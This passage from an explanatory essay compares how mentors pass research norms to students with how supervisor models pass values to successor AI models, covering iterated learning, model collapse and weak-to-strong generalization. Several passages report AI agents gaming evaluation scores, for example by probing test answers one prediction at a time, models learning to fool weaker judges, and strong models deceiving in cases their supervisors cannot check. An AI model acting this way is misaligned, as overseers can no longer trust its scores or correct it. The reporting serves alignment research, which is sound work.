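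|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 82.8% | 1.99 | 1.64 (0.94–2.85) |
| Open data, found by software | 8.8% | 2.09 | 2.21 (1.19–4.12) |
| Open data, checked by hand | 4.8% | 3.74 | 4.60 (1.86–11.35) |

If students whose mentors never shared data shared their own in 3% of papers, an odds ratio of 4.6 would mean that students whose mentors did share data shared theirs in about 12%. Most students in the second group would still not share their data.

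The association for open access was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the institution. Dutch universities had made deals with publishers, and the national research council required open access for the work it funded, so most papers were open whatever the mentor's habits. Sharing data was rare and largely voluntary, so the mentor's example could matter more. But the intervals for the two practices overlap, so the study doesn't show that mentors passed on only one of them.

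The association for data sharing may not mean that students learned the practice from their mentors. Biomedical mentors are usually co-authors of their students' thesis papers, and the mentor may have decided to share the data. Haven and colleagues point out that subject also matters, because geneticists can often share data that doctors studying patients must keep private. A student and mentor in genetics might both share data because geneticists usually do, and the analysis adjusted for institution but not for subfield. It also included only thesis papers, so it can't show whether students kept sharing data after they left.

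The researchers also looked for retractions, to see whether students and mentors shared a record of unreliable work. Among the 81,091 publications they could link to these people, journals had retracted only two, far too few to test whether retractions run in academic families. Some of the recent papers may yet be retracted, but a higher count would still be hard to interpret. In both retractions, the authors appear to have withdrawn the work because they had found honest mistakes, as organised scepticism requires. Several retractions in a lineage might reflect carelessness or an unusual willingness to correct mistakes, so researchers would need to know the reason for each one.

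### Students of mentors who patent

The best evidence that a mentor's attitude can pass on comes from patenting, which many scientists consider neither good nor bad. A patent makes an invention public but gives its owner control over its use, which is closer to solitariness than to communism. In *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) followed biomedical scientists from their training into their careers and found that those whose mentors patented were more likely to patent too. Because patents are public records, this finding is based on observed conduct.

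Liu and colleagues start from the fact that people choose each other for a few reasons and discover the rest later, which they call "partially deliberate" matching. A young biologist may join a laboratory because it studies the right protein, without asking about the mentor's attitude to business. If the mentor turns out to meet regularly with patent lawyers, the student is exposed to this largely by accident.

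Even so, mentors who patent may work on subjects that lead to patents. Suppose 100 students work on drugs and 100 on fruit flies, and that 80 of the drug students but only 20 of the fly students join mentors who patent. Suppose also that 30% of the drug students and 10% of the fly students later patent, whoever trains them. Then 26% of the students with patenting mentors would patent (24 drug students and two fly students out of 100), compared with 14% of the others, and mentors would seem to matter a great deal even though they had no influence. The researchers dealt with this problem partly by weighting.

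To correct for this, the analysis weights each student by the inverse of their probability of having the kind of mentor they had. A drug student with a patenting mentor had a probability of 0.8 and counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, while a fly student with such a mentor had a probability of 0.2 and counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The 80 drug students now count as 100 people, and so do the 20 fly students, so the weighted patenting rate is (30 + 10)/200 = 20%. The same calculation gives 20% for students of other mentors, so the false effect disappears. In the real data, an association remained after weighting.

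Like matching, weighting can't account for characteristics missing from the records. Liu and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences which mentor a student gets but has no other connection with whether the student later patents. If students steered towards patenting mentors by this factor go on to patent more, hidden ambition is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can rarely prove that a factor has no other connection with the outcome, but Liu and colleagues also drew on qualitative evidence, and all three approaches pointed to the mentor's influence.

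This is stronger evidence than a comparison of students' and mentors' habits at one moment, but it is less clear what the mentors passed on. A mentor who patents can teach a student how to file an application and introduce them to investors, so the student may gain know-how and contacts without changing their attitude to owning knowledge. Asking the same scientists, in an interview or survey, whether a finding should belong to its discoverer could help to separate attitudes from know-how and contacts.

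In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned each student a mentor who either was or wasn't an entrepreneur, so the results can't be explained by how students and mentors chose each other. Students with entrepreneur mentors were more likely to pursue entrepreneurial careers, mainly by joining young companies. The effect was strongest among students whose parents weren't entrepreneurs, which suggests that a mentor's example matters most to people who haven't had a similar one at home. The study is good evidence that mentors can influence later conduct, but choosing a career is different from keeping a norm that requires sacrifice.

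### Whether the mentor or the surroundings teach the norm

Students usually share a field, a building and a set of incentives with their mentor, and any of these could give both of them the same norms. The open access results fit this explanation well. Other researchers, using a comparable definition, found that just over 30% of biomedical papers worldwide were open, far below the Dutch figure. Dutch mentors are unlikely to be so much better at teaching openness, so national policy is a more plausible cause of the difference.

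Norms can also change too fast for mentoring to be the cause. Among the social scientists surveyed about open science, the share who had ever posted data or code or registered a study in advance rose from 49% in 2010 to 87% a decade later. Part of the rise is automatic, because anyone who has done one of these things once stays in the count. Still, many of these scientists must have taken up the practices after their training, or learned them from someone else because their mentors had never tried them. Students may even influence their mentors. Haven and colleagues note that doctoral students lead many campaigns for open science, and that two other researchers have proposed that students mentor their supervisors on research integrity.

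Departments and colleagues also matter. Anderson's *Normative orientations of university faculty and doctoral students* surveyed about 4,000 people and found that a department's climate affected which norms its members endorsed. Stuart and Ding's *When Do Scientists Become Entrepreneurs?* found that academic life scientists were more likely to start or advise biotechnology companies when their colleagues and co-authors were involved in commercial science. The second study measured observed conduct, and its finding means that a patenting mentor may be only one of several commercial influences on a student.

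Competition is probably the most important incentive. Anderson, Martinson and De Vries found more counter-normative behaviour in fields that scientists described as competitive. In a talk, *The Contrary Research Environment*, Anderson concluded that ethics training influences misbehaviour far less than scientists' working environment does. Yet an earlier survey by her group, which Bray and von Storch summarise, found no clear differences between most disciplines in the norms scientists endorsed. A scientist's surroundings may therefore affect what they do more than what they say is right. Incentives can also work by selection, and simulations suggest that rewarding publications alone could lower a field's rigour over generations.

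But the mentor is part of those surroundings. *Leading by example*, a paper on supervisors as role models, describes an ethical leader as someone who behaves well and uses rewards and sanctions to reinforce good behaviour. A mentor who delays a paper until the data are public sets an example and also changes the student's incentives. While the student remains in that laboratory, nobody can tell whether the student is following the example or responding to the incentives.

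These studies suggest that mentors influence some kinds of conduct, but that policies and colleagues can easily matter more. The evidence is better for patenting, which is often rewarded, than for honesty that goes against a scientist's own interests. A stronger test would compare students of different mentors after they moved to similar jobs, and students of the same mentor after they moved to places with different incentives. If students kept a mentor's habits after the move, even when this put them at a disadvantage, the mentor probably passed on a value.

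AI developers could separate these influences more cleanly. They could train copies of one base model with supervisor models that either admit their failures or hide them. In each group, they could reward half the copies for admitting failure and the other half only for completing tasks. They could then give all the copies new tasks on which admitting failure brought no reward. If the supervisor's example made a difference only among copies that had also been rewarded for admitting failure, the example would not be enough to preserve honesty when training rewards only success.

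## Forecasting change over many generations

An experiment of that kind would cover one step, from a supervisor model to its successor, but a value that survives one step may disappear after twenty. If 95% of students in each generation kept a value and nobody who lacked it ever acquired it, only 36% would hold it twenty generations later. This calculation ignores the fact that students can also acquire a value their mentor lacked, choose whom to copy, or never train anyone themselves. Psychologists, anthropologists and population geneticists have built models that allow for these complications, and the models' forecasts differ sharply.

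### Iterated learning

Children learn a language from people who once learned it as children. Researchers call this kind of chain iterated learning, and Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out its long-run outcome. Each learner in their model starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. The learner sees data from the previous learner, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, and picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the updated probabilities. It then produces data for the next learner.

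Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance that a learner in such a chain holds a given hypothesis moves towards that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first teacher believed. This happens because the prior influences every generation, while the first teacher influences the chain only once.

Suppose learners can adopt rule A, "mention a failure if someone asks", or rule B, "always mention a failure". Their prior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Each learner sees one example of the teacher's behavior, which fits the teacher's rule with probability 0.9 and the other rule with probability 0.1. The first teacher holds B.

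If the example fits B, the learner gives B a probability of

(0.9 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.692

If it fits A, the probability of B is

(0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.027

The first teacher's example fits B nine times out of ten, so the first learner adopts B with probability 0.9 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.027, or about 0.63. A learner whose teacher holds A adopts B with probability 0.1 × 0.692 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 0.09. The difference between these two figures, 0.53, is the share of the first teacher's influence that survives each step:

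probability of B after *n* generations = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.53ⁿ

After five generations the probability is 0.23, and it goes on falling towards 0.20. Seeing more examples makes learners rely less on their prior, which slows the decline:

| Examples per generation | Probability of B after one generation | After five | Generations until it falls below 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 15 |
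| 5 | 0.97 | 0.85 | about 50 |

With five examples, a test of the first learner would show almost perfect transmission, but the chain would still end up in the same place. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes a simple model of language evolution in which chains with a fixed amount of training soon stop passing on anything new. It proposes a training method that keeps the prior from taking over, but the method preserves only a broad group of hypotheses, not their original proportions. Similarly, a lineage might keep both honesty and kindness but change which one takes priority when they conflict.

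The theory's main weakness is that its result depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish also considered learners who always adopt the most probable one. In the case above, such a learner would adopt whichever rule fitted the single example. The probability of B would be 0.66 after five generations and would settle at 0.50 instead of 0.20. But if the prior for A were 0.95, every learner would adopt A regardless of the example, and B would vanish in one generation. Forecasters therefore need to know the learning rule as well as the prior.

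Griffiths and Kalish also assumed that every learner has the same prior and learns from only one person. In later models, learners heard from several people, or the world influenced what they talked about, and the outcome no longer reflected only the prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites experiments in which chains of people who didn't need to communicate ended up with degenerate languages, while those who did developed languages that were both learnable and expressive. In another experiment it cites, a good confirmation of the basic theory, people learned a mathematical relationship from one another's answers and converged on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relationship the chain started with.

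Griffiths and Kalish use the term "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, whether or not it is innate. For a language model, this includes its pretraining and the habits of its base model. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains of this kind to reveal a language model's priors, though it cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. A similar chain could give developers early warning of which values a base model tends to fall back on.

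### Copying the most skilled person

Learners in these chains accept whatever teacher they get, but people learning a craft can often see whose work is best. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used this ability to explain an archaeological puzzle. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Over the following millennia, Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and probably cold-weather clothing. By the time Europeans arrived, their whole toolkit had about 24 items, although their stone tools had improved slightly.

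In Henrich's model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount *a*, which is larger for skills that are hard to learn. The copies also vary by an amount *b*, and a few learners surpass the original through luck or experiment. Starting from the Price equation, Henrich derived the change in average skill per generation:

change in mean skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

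The constant 0.577 comes from the distribution he chose for the copies, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good ones.

If *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the learners end up, on average, 4 − 0.577 = 3.42 below the person they copied. In a group of 20, the best person is about ln 20 = 3.00 above the average, so the next generation's average falls by 0.43. In a group of 100, the best person is about 4.61 above the average, so the next generation's average rises by 1.18. The average stays the same in a group of about 31.

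Harder skills take more people to sustain. With *b* still at 1, a skill with *a* = 6 breaks even at about 230 learners. Henrich estimated that about 800 Tasmanians might have been learning a given skill at any time. A group of that size could sustain skills with *a* up to about 7.3 but would gradually lose harder ones. This would explain how stone tools could improve while bone tools disappeared.

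Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that this result depends on everyone copying the best person. They cite simulations in which learners copied the most common behaviour or only their parents, and group size made no difference to skill. When learners copied people at random, group size affected skill only within a certain range. They also argue that children in small-scale societies learn largely from their parents, and that a group can make up for losing its best practitioners by practising more.

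Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people in such societies learn first from their parents and later from anyone they see doing better. Henrich's original paper had already allowed for this. If a share *p* of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents, his formula multiplies the whole change by *p*, so the break-even size stays the same.

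That answer is incomplete because the formula assumes that people who copy their parents lose no skill in doing so. If they also fall short of the person they copy, progress depends on how many people copy the most skilled person. A group in which only half do so would need roughly twice as many people to keep its skill from declining.

The field evidence is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found richer and more complex toolkits in larger populations across 40 farming and herding societies. But *Expanding the causal menu* cites a tally by Collard and others in which more than two-thirds of tests failed to support the population-size hypothesis. Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative tests counted residents, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share know-how, and that laboratory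 experiments support the theory. The mechanism is plausible wherever learners can identify and copy the best person, but a headcount alone is a poor basis for a forecast.

A company that trains many candidate models and builds on the best one gains from having more candidates in the same way, but only in traits that affect its choice. If honesty doesn't affect the scores and is unrelated to anything that does, the chosen model will on average be no more honest than the others. The ln *N* term then disappears, and with the same values of *a* and *b*, honesty would fall by 3.42 per generation however many candidates the company trained.

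### Selection that favours careless methods

Honesty would do worse still if dishonest candidates scored higher. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated a similar problem in a community of 100 laboratories that pass their methods on to new ones. Each laboratory has a power, *W*, which is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. It also has a level of effort, *e*, from 1 to 100, which measures the care it takes to avoid false positives, or findings of effects that don't exist. Its false-positive rate is

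*W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

Effort also takes time. In each time step, a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. Only one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result of a new study but no negative ones. For laboratories with a power of 0.8 that test only new hypotheses, these rules imply the following:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
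|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.62 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 68.0 | 88% |

A laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes about two and a half times as much as one with an effort of 75, mostly because it gets more false positives.

After each step, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks ten at random again, and the one that has earned the most from its publications founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort, with a 1% chance of a small random change. Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory at an effort of 75 and held power constant. Average effort fell to a very low level, and false discoveries increased.

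Every laboratory in the simulation keeps working the way it learned to, and none cheats or decides to cut corners. Laboratories that happen to be slightly less careful publish more, so more new laboratories inherit their methods. In the Price equation, this is a negative selection term.

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat each other's studies. When a published finding failed to replicate, its laboratory lost 100 times what the finding had earned, but effort still collapsed. Making half of all studies replications slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In a simpler version without inheritance, frequent replication could leave careful laboratories better off on average, but the careless laboratories that weren't caught earned the most. Since the top earner among ten founds each new laboratory, those lucky few influence the next generation more than the average does.

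Data from real research fit this account. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies published between 1960 and 2011, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences. The studies' average power to detect a small effect was only 0.24, and it had not improved despite decades of advice to use larger samples. This shows that poor methods persisted, but it does not show that students learned them from successful mentors.

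For forecasting, the model's weakest part is how it handles inheritance. New laboratories copy their parent's effort almost exactly, but there is little direct evidence on how closely real students follow their mentors' rigour. The simulated laboratories also never change their methods after they open, though many social scientists took up open science in mid-career. The speed of the simulated decline has little value as a forecast, because each run lasted a million steps, or about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes. The direction of change depends on the rewards. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) found that these two reforms can slow the decline.

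### Losing rare traits by chance

A trait can also disappear even when nobody selects against it and no learner is biased against it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described an example in AI called model collapse. They trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output, and rare content disappeared first. When they kept 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. Other researchers soon found that developers could avoid collapse by keeping all the original data and adding the generated text to it.

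*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that the simplest form of this retraining is identical to the Wright-Fisher process, population geneticists' standard model of chance loss. In this form, a model's knowledge is a set of items, each with its own frequency. Its successor is trained on *n* samples of its output, and each item's new frequency is its share of those samples. If *n* is 200, an item with a frequency of one in 1,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing, in which case the successor can't pass it on.

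Gilestro measures diversity, *H*, as the probability that two items drawn at random are different. In each generation, two draws have a 1/*n* chance of tracing back to the same sample, so diversity shrinks on average by that fraction:

*H* after *t* generations = *H* at the start × (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ

With 200 samples, overall diversity takes about 138 generations to halve, but most of the rarest items disappear almost immediately. A lineage can therefore score well on a general measure long after it has lost a rare but important behaviour.

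Now suppose that developers add *m* samples of verified real data to each generation's training set. Diversity then settles at a stable level. When real samples are a small minority, the level is approximately

2*m*/(2*m* + 1)

of the diversity in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, whether the successor also sees 200 samples from its parent or a million. A larger training set dilutes the real data, but it also loses less by chance, and the two effects cancel out. Gilestro concludes that the absolute number of real samples matters, not their share.

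Protecting a particular rare item takes far more data. An item with frequency *p* has a probability of about 1 − e^(−*mp*) of appearing at least once among *m* real samples. If people admit a certain kind of mistake in one document out of 10,000, developers would need 10,000 real documents per generation for a 63% chance of including an example, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Choosing the documents deliberately helps a lot. When Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics, drawing all the real data from one topic saved about half of that topic's rare items, compared with 7% when the same amount of data covered all ten.

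Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested the theory on chains of simple language models that predict each word from the two before it. The first generation learned from Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. When later generations learned only from their predecessor's output, their training text kept 20% of its original rare-word coverage after 12 generations. It kept 49% with 10% fresh text in each generation, and 86% with 50%. The Wright-Fisher process predicted these figures to within one percentage point without being fitted to them. But all the training sets were the same size, so the test can't show whether the number or the share of fresh samples mattered.

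More realistic models can lose either less or more than the theory predicts. Le also trained chains of a small pretrained language model, OPT-125m, which kept 59% of rare-word coverage after ten generations without fresh text, whereas chance loss alone would have left 33%. Every generation started from the same pretrained weights, which probably supplied many of the missing words. The pull of the base model, which threatened rule B in the earlier example, helped to preserve knowledge here. Gilestro's image generator lost more diversity than the theory predicted because it favoured common images. Trained on its own drawings of handwritten digits, it went from 30 kinds of digit to one in 15 generations. It needed about 10% real images to keep all 30, roughly twice the share that preserved 95% of diversity in the simulation.

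Such a bias also limits the rule that only the number of real samples matters. Suppose that each successor shows a trait 5% less often than its parent's examples do. If developers add ten real samples to 200 from the parent, the trait settles at half its frequency in the real data. If they add ten to a million, it settles at about 0.02% of that frequency, because the 5% loss doesn't shrink as the training set grows. Developers therefore need a fixed share of real examples to counter a systematic bias, although a fixed number is enough when losses are random.

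The bias may come from the learner's prior. *Neutral evolution* (2011) describes how Reali and Griffiths derived a form of chance loss from Bayesian iterated learning, so the two theories can describe the same chain. The prior pulls the average frequency in one direction, and the limited number of examples makes individual chains wander around that average.

### Which model fits a skill, a norm or an AI value

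Henrich's model suits a skill when learners can tell who is best and whether their own copy works, as the laser builders could. When very few people have a skill and nobody is competing to copy them, a model in which skills are lost by chance fits better. The difficulty of making Fogbank again is an example of such a loss.

The forecast for a norm depends on what employers and funders reward. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation suits the norm of careful work, which slows publication and which employers rarely check. It would give the wrong forecast for open access in the Netherlands, where funding rules favour it. The simulation is also of little use for forecasting norms that scientists pick up mid-career from colleagues.

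Iterated learning is the best starting point for forecasting how an AI value will change, because a successor's base model influences how it interprets its supervisor's examples and grades. Chance loss matters for conduct that rarely appears in training data, such as admitting an unusual kind of mistake. The laboratory simulation applies whenever developers choose between candidates by scores that a model could raise by being less honest. All three processes can affect the same value at once.

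Developers can make a rough forecast without knowing a model's prior. They need two probabilities, which experiments on lineages of models can estimate: the chance *k* that a successor has the value if its supervisor has it, and the chance *r* that it has the value if its supervisor lacks it. If these stay constant, Griffiths and Kalish's calculation for two hypotheses gives the long-run probability of finding the value, even if the learners aren't Bayesian:

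long-run probability = *r*/(*r* + 1 − *k*)

Suppose each generation has a 98% chance of keeping a value its predecessor had (*k* = 0.98) and a 5% chance of regaining one its predecessor lacked (*r* = 0.05). A lineage that starts with the value has an 85% chance of having it after ten generations, but only a 71% chance in the long run. Halving the failure rate, so that *k* is 0.99, raises the long-run figure to 83%. Raising *r* to 0.50 instead gives 96%. Ways of restoring a lost value, such as training on verified human examples, can therefore matter more than making each generation slightly more faithful to the last.

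The two probabilities probably do not stay constant for AI. Each successor may be built on a new base model and be much more capable than its supervisor, so a value that passed reliably between the last two models may not pass to the next. Developers would have to estimate *k* and *r* again for each new base model, using a supervisor that is weaker than the model it trains.

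## Training a stronger model with a weaker supervisor

Mentors in science mostly correct students while the mentors are still ahead, but a supervisor model may have to grade a student that has already surpassed it. The supervisor's corrections become less reliable as the student improves, even if the supervisor's judgement stays the same. Suppose the supervisor correctly judges 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If a student gets 50 of 100 answers right, the supervisor rejects 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so 80% of its rejections are justified. If a stronger student gets 95 right, the supervisor rejects four wrong answers and 19 right ones, so only 17% of its rejections are justified. A student that learned from all of them could easily get worse.

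A stronger student's mistakes are also likely to be harder to spot. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. These errors made up at least 70% of the total in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats. Training can teach the student to produce more of the wrong answers that its judge accepts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found that models learned to fool less accurate judges more thoroughly. But nearly all the judges were at least as large as the student, so the effect of using a judge weaker than the student remains unclear.

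A scientist who has surpassed a mentor can ignore the mentor's bad advice, but training changes a model's weights even when the supervisor's grade is wrong. A supervisor can still help without knowing the answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answers. Training then teaches the strong model to give, without seeing the criticism, the answers it would have given after seeing it.

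### How much of the gap a student recovers

People may one day have to supervise models that outperform them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) studied this problem experimentally in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which OpenAI first released in December 2023. They used a small model in place of the human supervisors.

They first trained the small model on correct answers, which made it a competent but fallible supervisor. It labelled new examples, and they trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. This copy's score is the ceiling in their measure:

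performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, which gives it a score of 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0.

The measure becomes erratic when the supervisor is close to the ceiling. With a supervisor at 79% and a ceiling of 80%, a student at 77% would score −2, or −200%. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports values as extreme as −1,315% and 1,538%, which are possible only when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is tiny.

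Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | What the student had to do | Gap recovered with simple training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Choose between two answers about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
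| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

A student can beat its supervisor because it has already learned much about the task in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. Burns and colleagues strengthened this effect by also rewarding the student for its own confident predictions, even when the labels contradicted them. This raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the weakest supervisor.

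Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues inferred this because students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions.

The poor result on reward modelling matters most for passing on values, because developers use reward models to score a model's behaviour in reinforcement learning. Extra pretraining on the chatbot conversations, without people's ratings of them, improved recovery by roughly 10–20%, but most of the gap remained.

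### Passing labels through intermediate models

Models could form a chain in which each supervises a slightly stronger one. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess, using two intermediate sizes between the first supervisor and the final student. The chain recovered more of the gap than direct supervision did, especially for large students. In early tests, chaining helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

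They suspect the difference depends on how recovery changes with the size of the step. Suppose the first supervisor scores 60, and training on correct answers would bring an intermediate model to 70 and the final student to 80. If a student recovers 60% of a small gap but only 30% of a large one, direct supervision brings the final student to 66. In a chain, the intermediate model reaches 66 and then supervises the final student, which reaches 66 + 0.6 × 14 = 74.4. But smaller steps help little if recovery is only 10% at every step, because the chain then reaches 62.9, compared with 62 for direct supervision.

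Later experiments also found partial benefits from intermediate models. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), an intermediate model reduced a form of deception in which the strong model misbehaves in cases outside the weak model's knowledge. The intermediate model's knowledge probably covered some of those cases, which left fewer opportunities for deception. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tested a chain from a weak model through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini. This gave some protection against the weak model's errors, but the final model still lost accuracy.

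The original study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023 preprint), concluded that simple chains would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

### Unfamiliar cases and imperfect labels

In the original experiment, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Their supervisor learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, then labelled distorted ones. For 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion, the stronger student ended up less accurate than its supervisor.

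Their remedy, called RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first learns from examples on which all the supervisors agree. It then learns how much weight to give each supervisor, and usually gives the most to the best one without outside information about which that is. The researchers also tried the method on values, or at least preferences. In this test, supervisors that had learned to judge helpfulness labeled answers for harmlessness. Across the preference tests, RAVEN did 33% better than the best alternative.

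RAVEN relies on the supervisors making different mistakes. If a company's older models all share a blind spot, they will give the same wrong label, and the student may learn it in the first stage.

Le and colleagues tested whether students could apply what they had learned to unfamiliar data. They trained reward models on one dataset of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested them on other datasets about the same quality. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on its own dataset but by only 0.52 on another. A second improved on its own dataset but fell 0.39 points below its supervisor elsewhere. Part of what these students learned was specific to the dataset they were trained on.

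Penalizing the student for moving too far from the pretrained model's internal representations often helped. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, although one student still did worse than its supervisor on unfamiliar data. Weak supervision may therefore damage a strong model's understanding of helpfulness as well as draw it out.

The strong model can also correct the weak labels before training on them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses this approach mathematically. It treats the strong model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", or ways of answering, and alignment as a change in how often the model uses each one.

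For example, suppose a base model can answer frankly or flatteringly, and developers want only frank answers. They show it a few of the weak supervisor's frank answers and ask it to relabel the data. If those examples make it 95% sure that frankness is wanted, about 5% of its new labels will still be flattering, however much data it relabels. Somerstep and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, both refinement and direct training on weak labels leave an error that more data can't eliminate. They describe a procedure that avoids this error, but it may be impractical for real language models.

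### Handing skills to a successor

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, tested a method for using one generation of model to help train the next. Ordinary distillation can hold the successor near the weaker model's level, so reverse distillation uses the weaker model only to speed up improvements that an automatic checker already supports.

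The successor attempts a problem, the checker scores the attempt, and reinforcement learning turns the score into a proposed change, **g**, in the successor's preferences for the next piece of text. The researchers also compare the weaker model before and after its own reinforcement learning. The difference gives a direction, **d**, which represents what that model learned. They then enlarge the part of **g** that lies along **d**:

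new change = **g** + λ(**d** · **g**)**d**

The usual value of λ is 0.5. If **g** is (4, 3) and **d** is (1, 0), the new change is (6, 3). If **g** is (−4, 3) instead, the change becomes (−6, 3) once the method is at full strength, so the successor can also move away from the weaker model faster when the checker supports that. If **g** is zero, the weaker model has no effect.

The researchers used a teacher with 4 billion weights and a successor with 8 billion. Averaged over five points during training, the successor scored 51.9 on mathematics, compared with 38.7 for its teacher and 44.0 for the best competing method. On logic puzzles it scored 55.2, compared with 44.7 for the teacher and 44.4 for the best competitor. On one kind of puzzle, a successor trained by a teacher that solved 29% solved about 88%.

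The successor didn't pick up its teacher's style. Across 101 features of writing, such as punctuation and connecting words, it was closer to a model trained with the checker alone than to its teacher. A lineage trained this way might avoid inheriting some unwanted habits, perhaps including traits hidden in a teacher's text. But this method would be an unreliable way to pass on honesty, because the teacher's influence depends on changes that the checker proposes. Scoring only the final answer gives the checker no basis for proposing a change towards honesty.

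*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also relies on automatic scores, but keeps the weaker model's failed attempts in the training data, whereas some filters discard them all. It compares attempts at a task that begin alike and then diverge, so that the stronger model can learn which step led to failure. However, the stronger model may learn how to avoid failing without learning to report when it has failed.

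### AI systems that study weak supervision

AI systems have begun to do this research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to train a strong model with help from a much weaker one. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The strong model's main task was to predict which chatbot answers people preferred, similar to the reward modelling on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only 10%.

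In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

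The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak supervisor. Others worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

The 0.97 result is strong evidence that a weak supervisor can help draw out much of what a model knows about people's preferences. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a system that held the correct labels. A company trying to pass on a value beyond what people can judge would have no such system.

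A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours and one try. Here too, the agents worked on failures that people already knew how to measure.

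### Judges that prefer similar models

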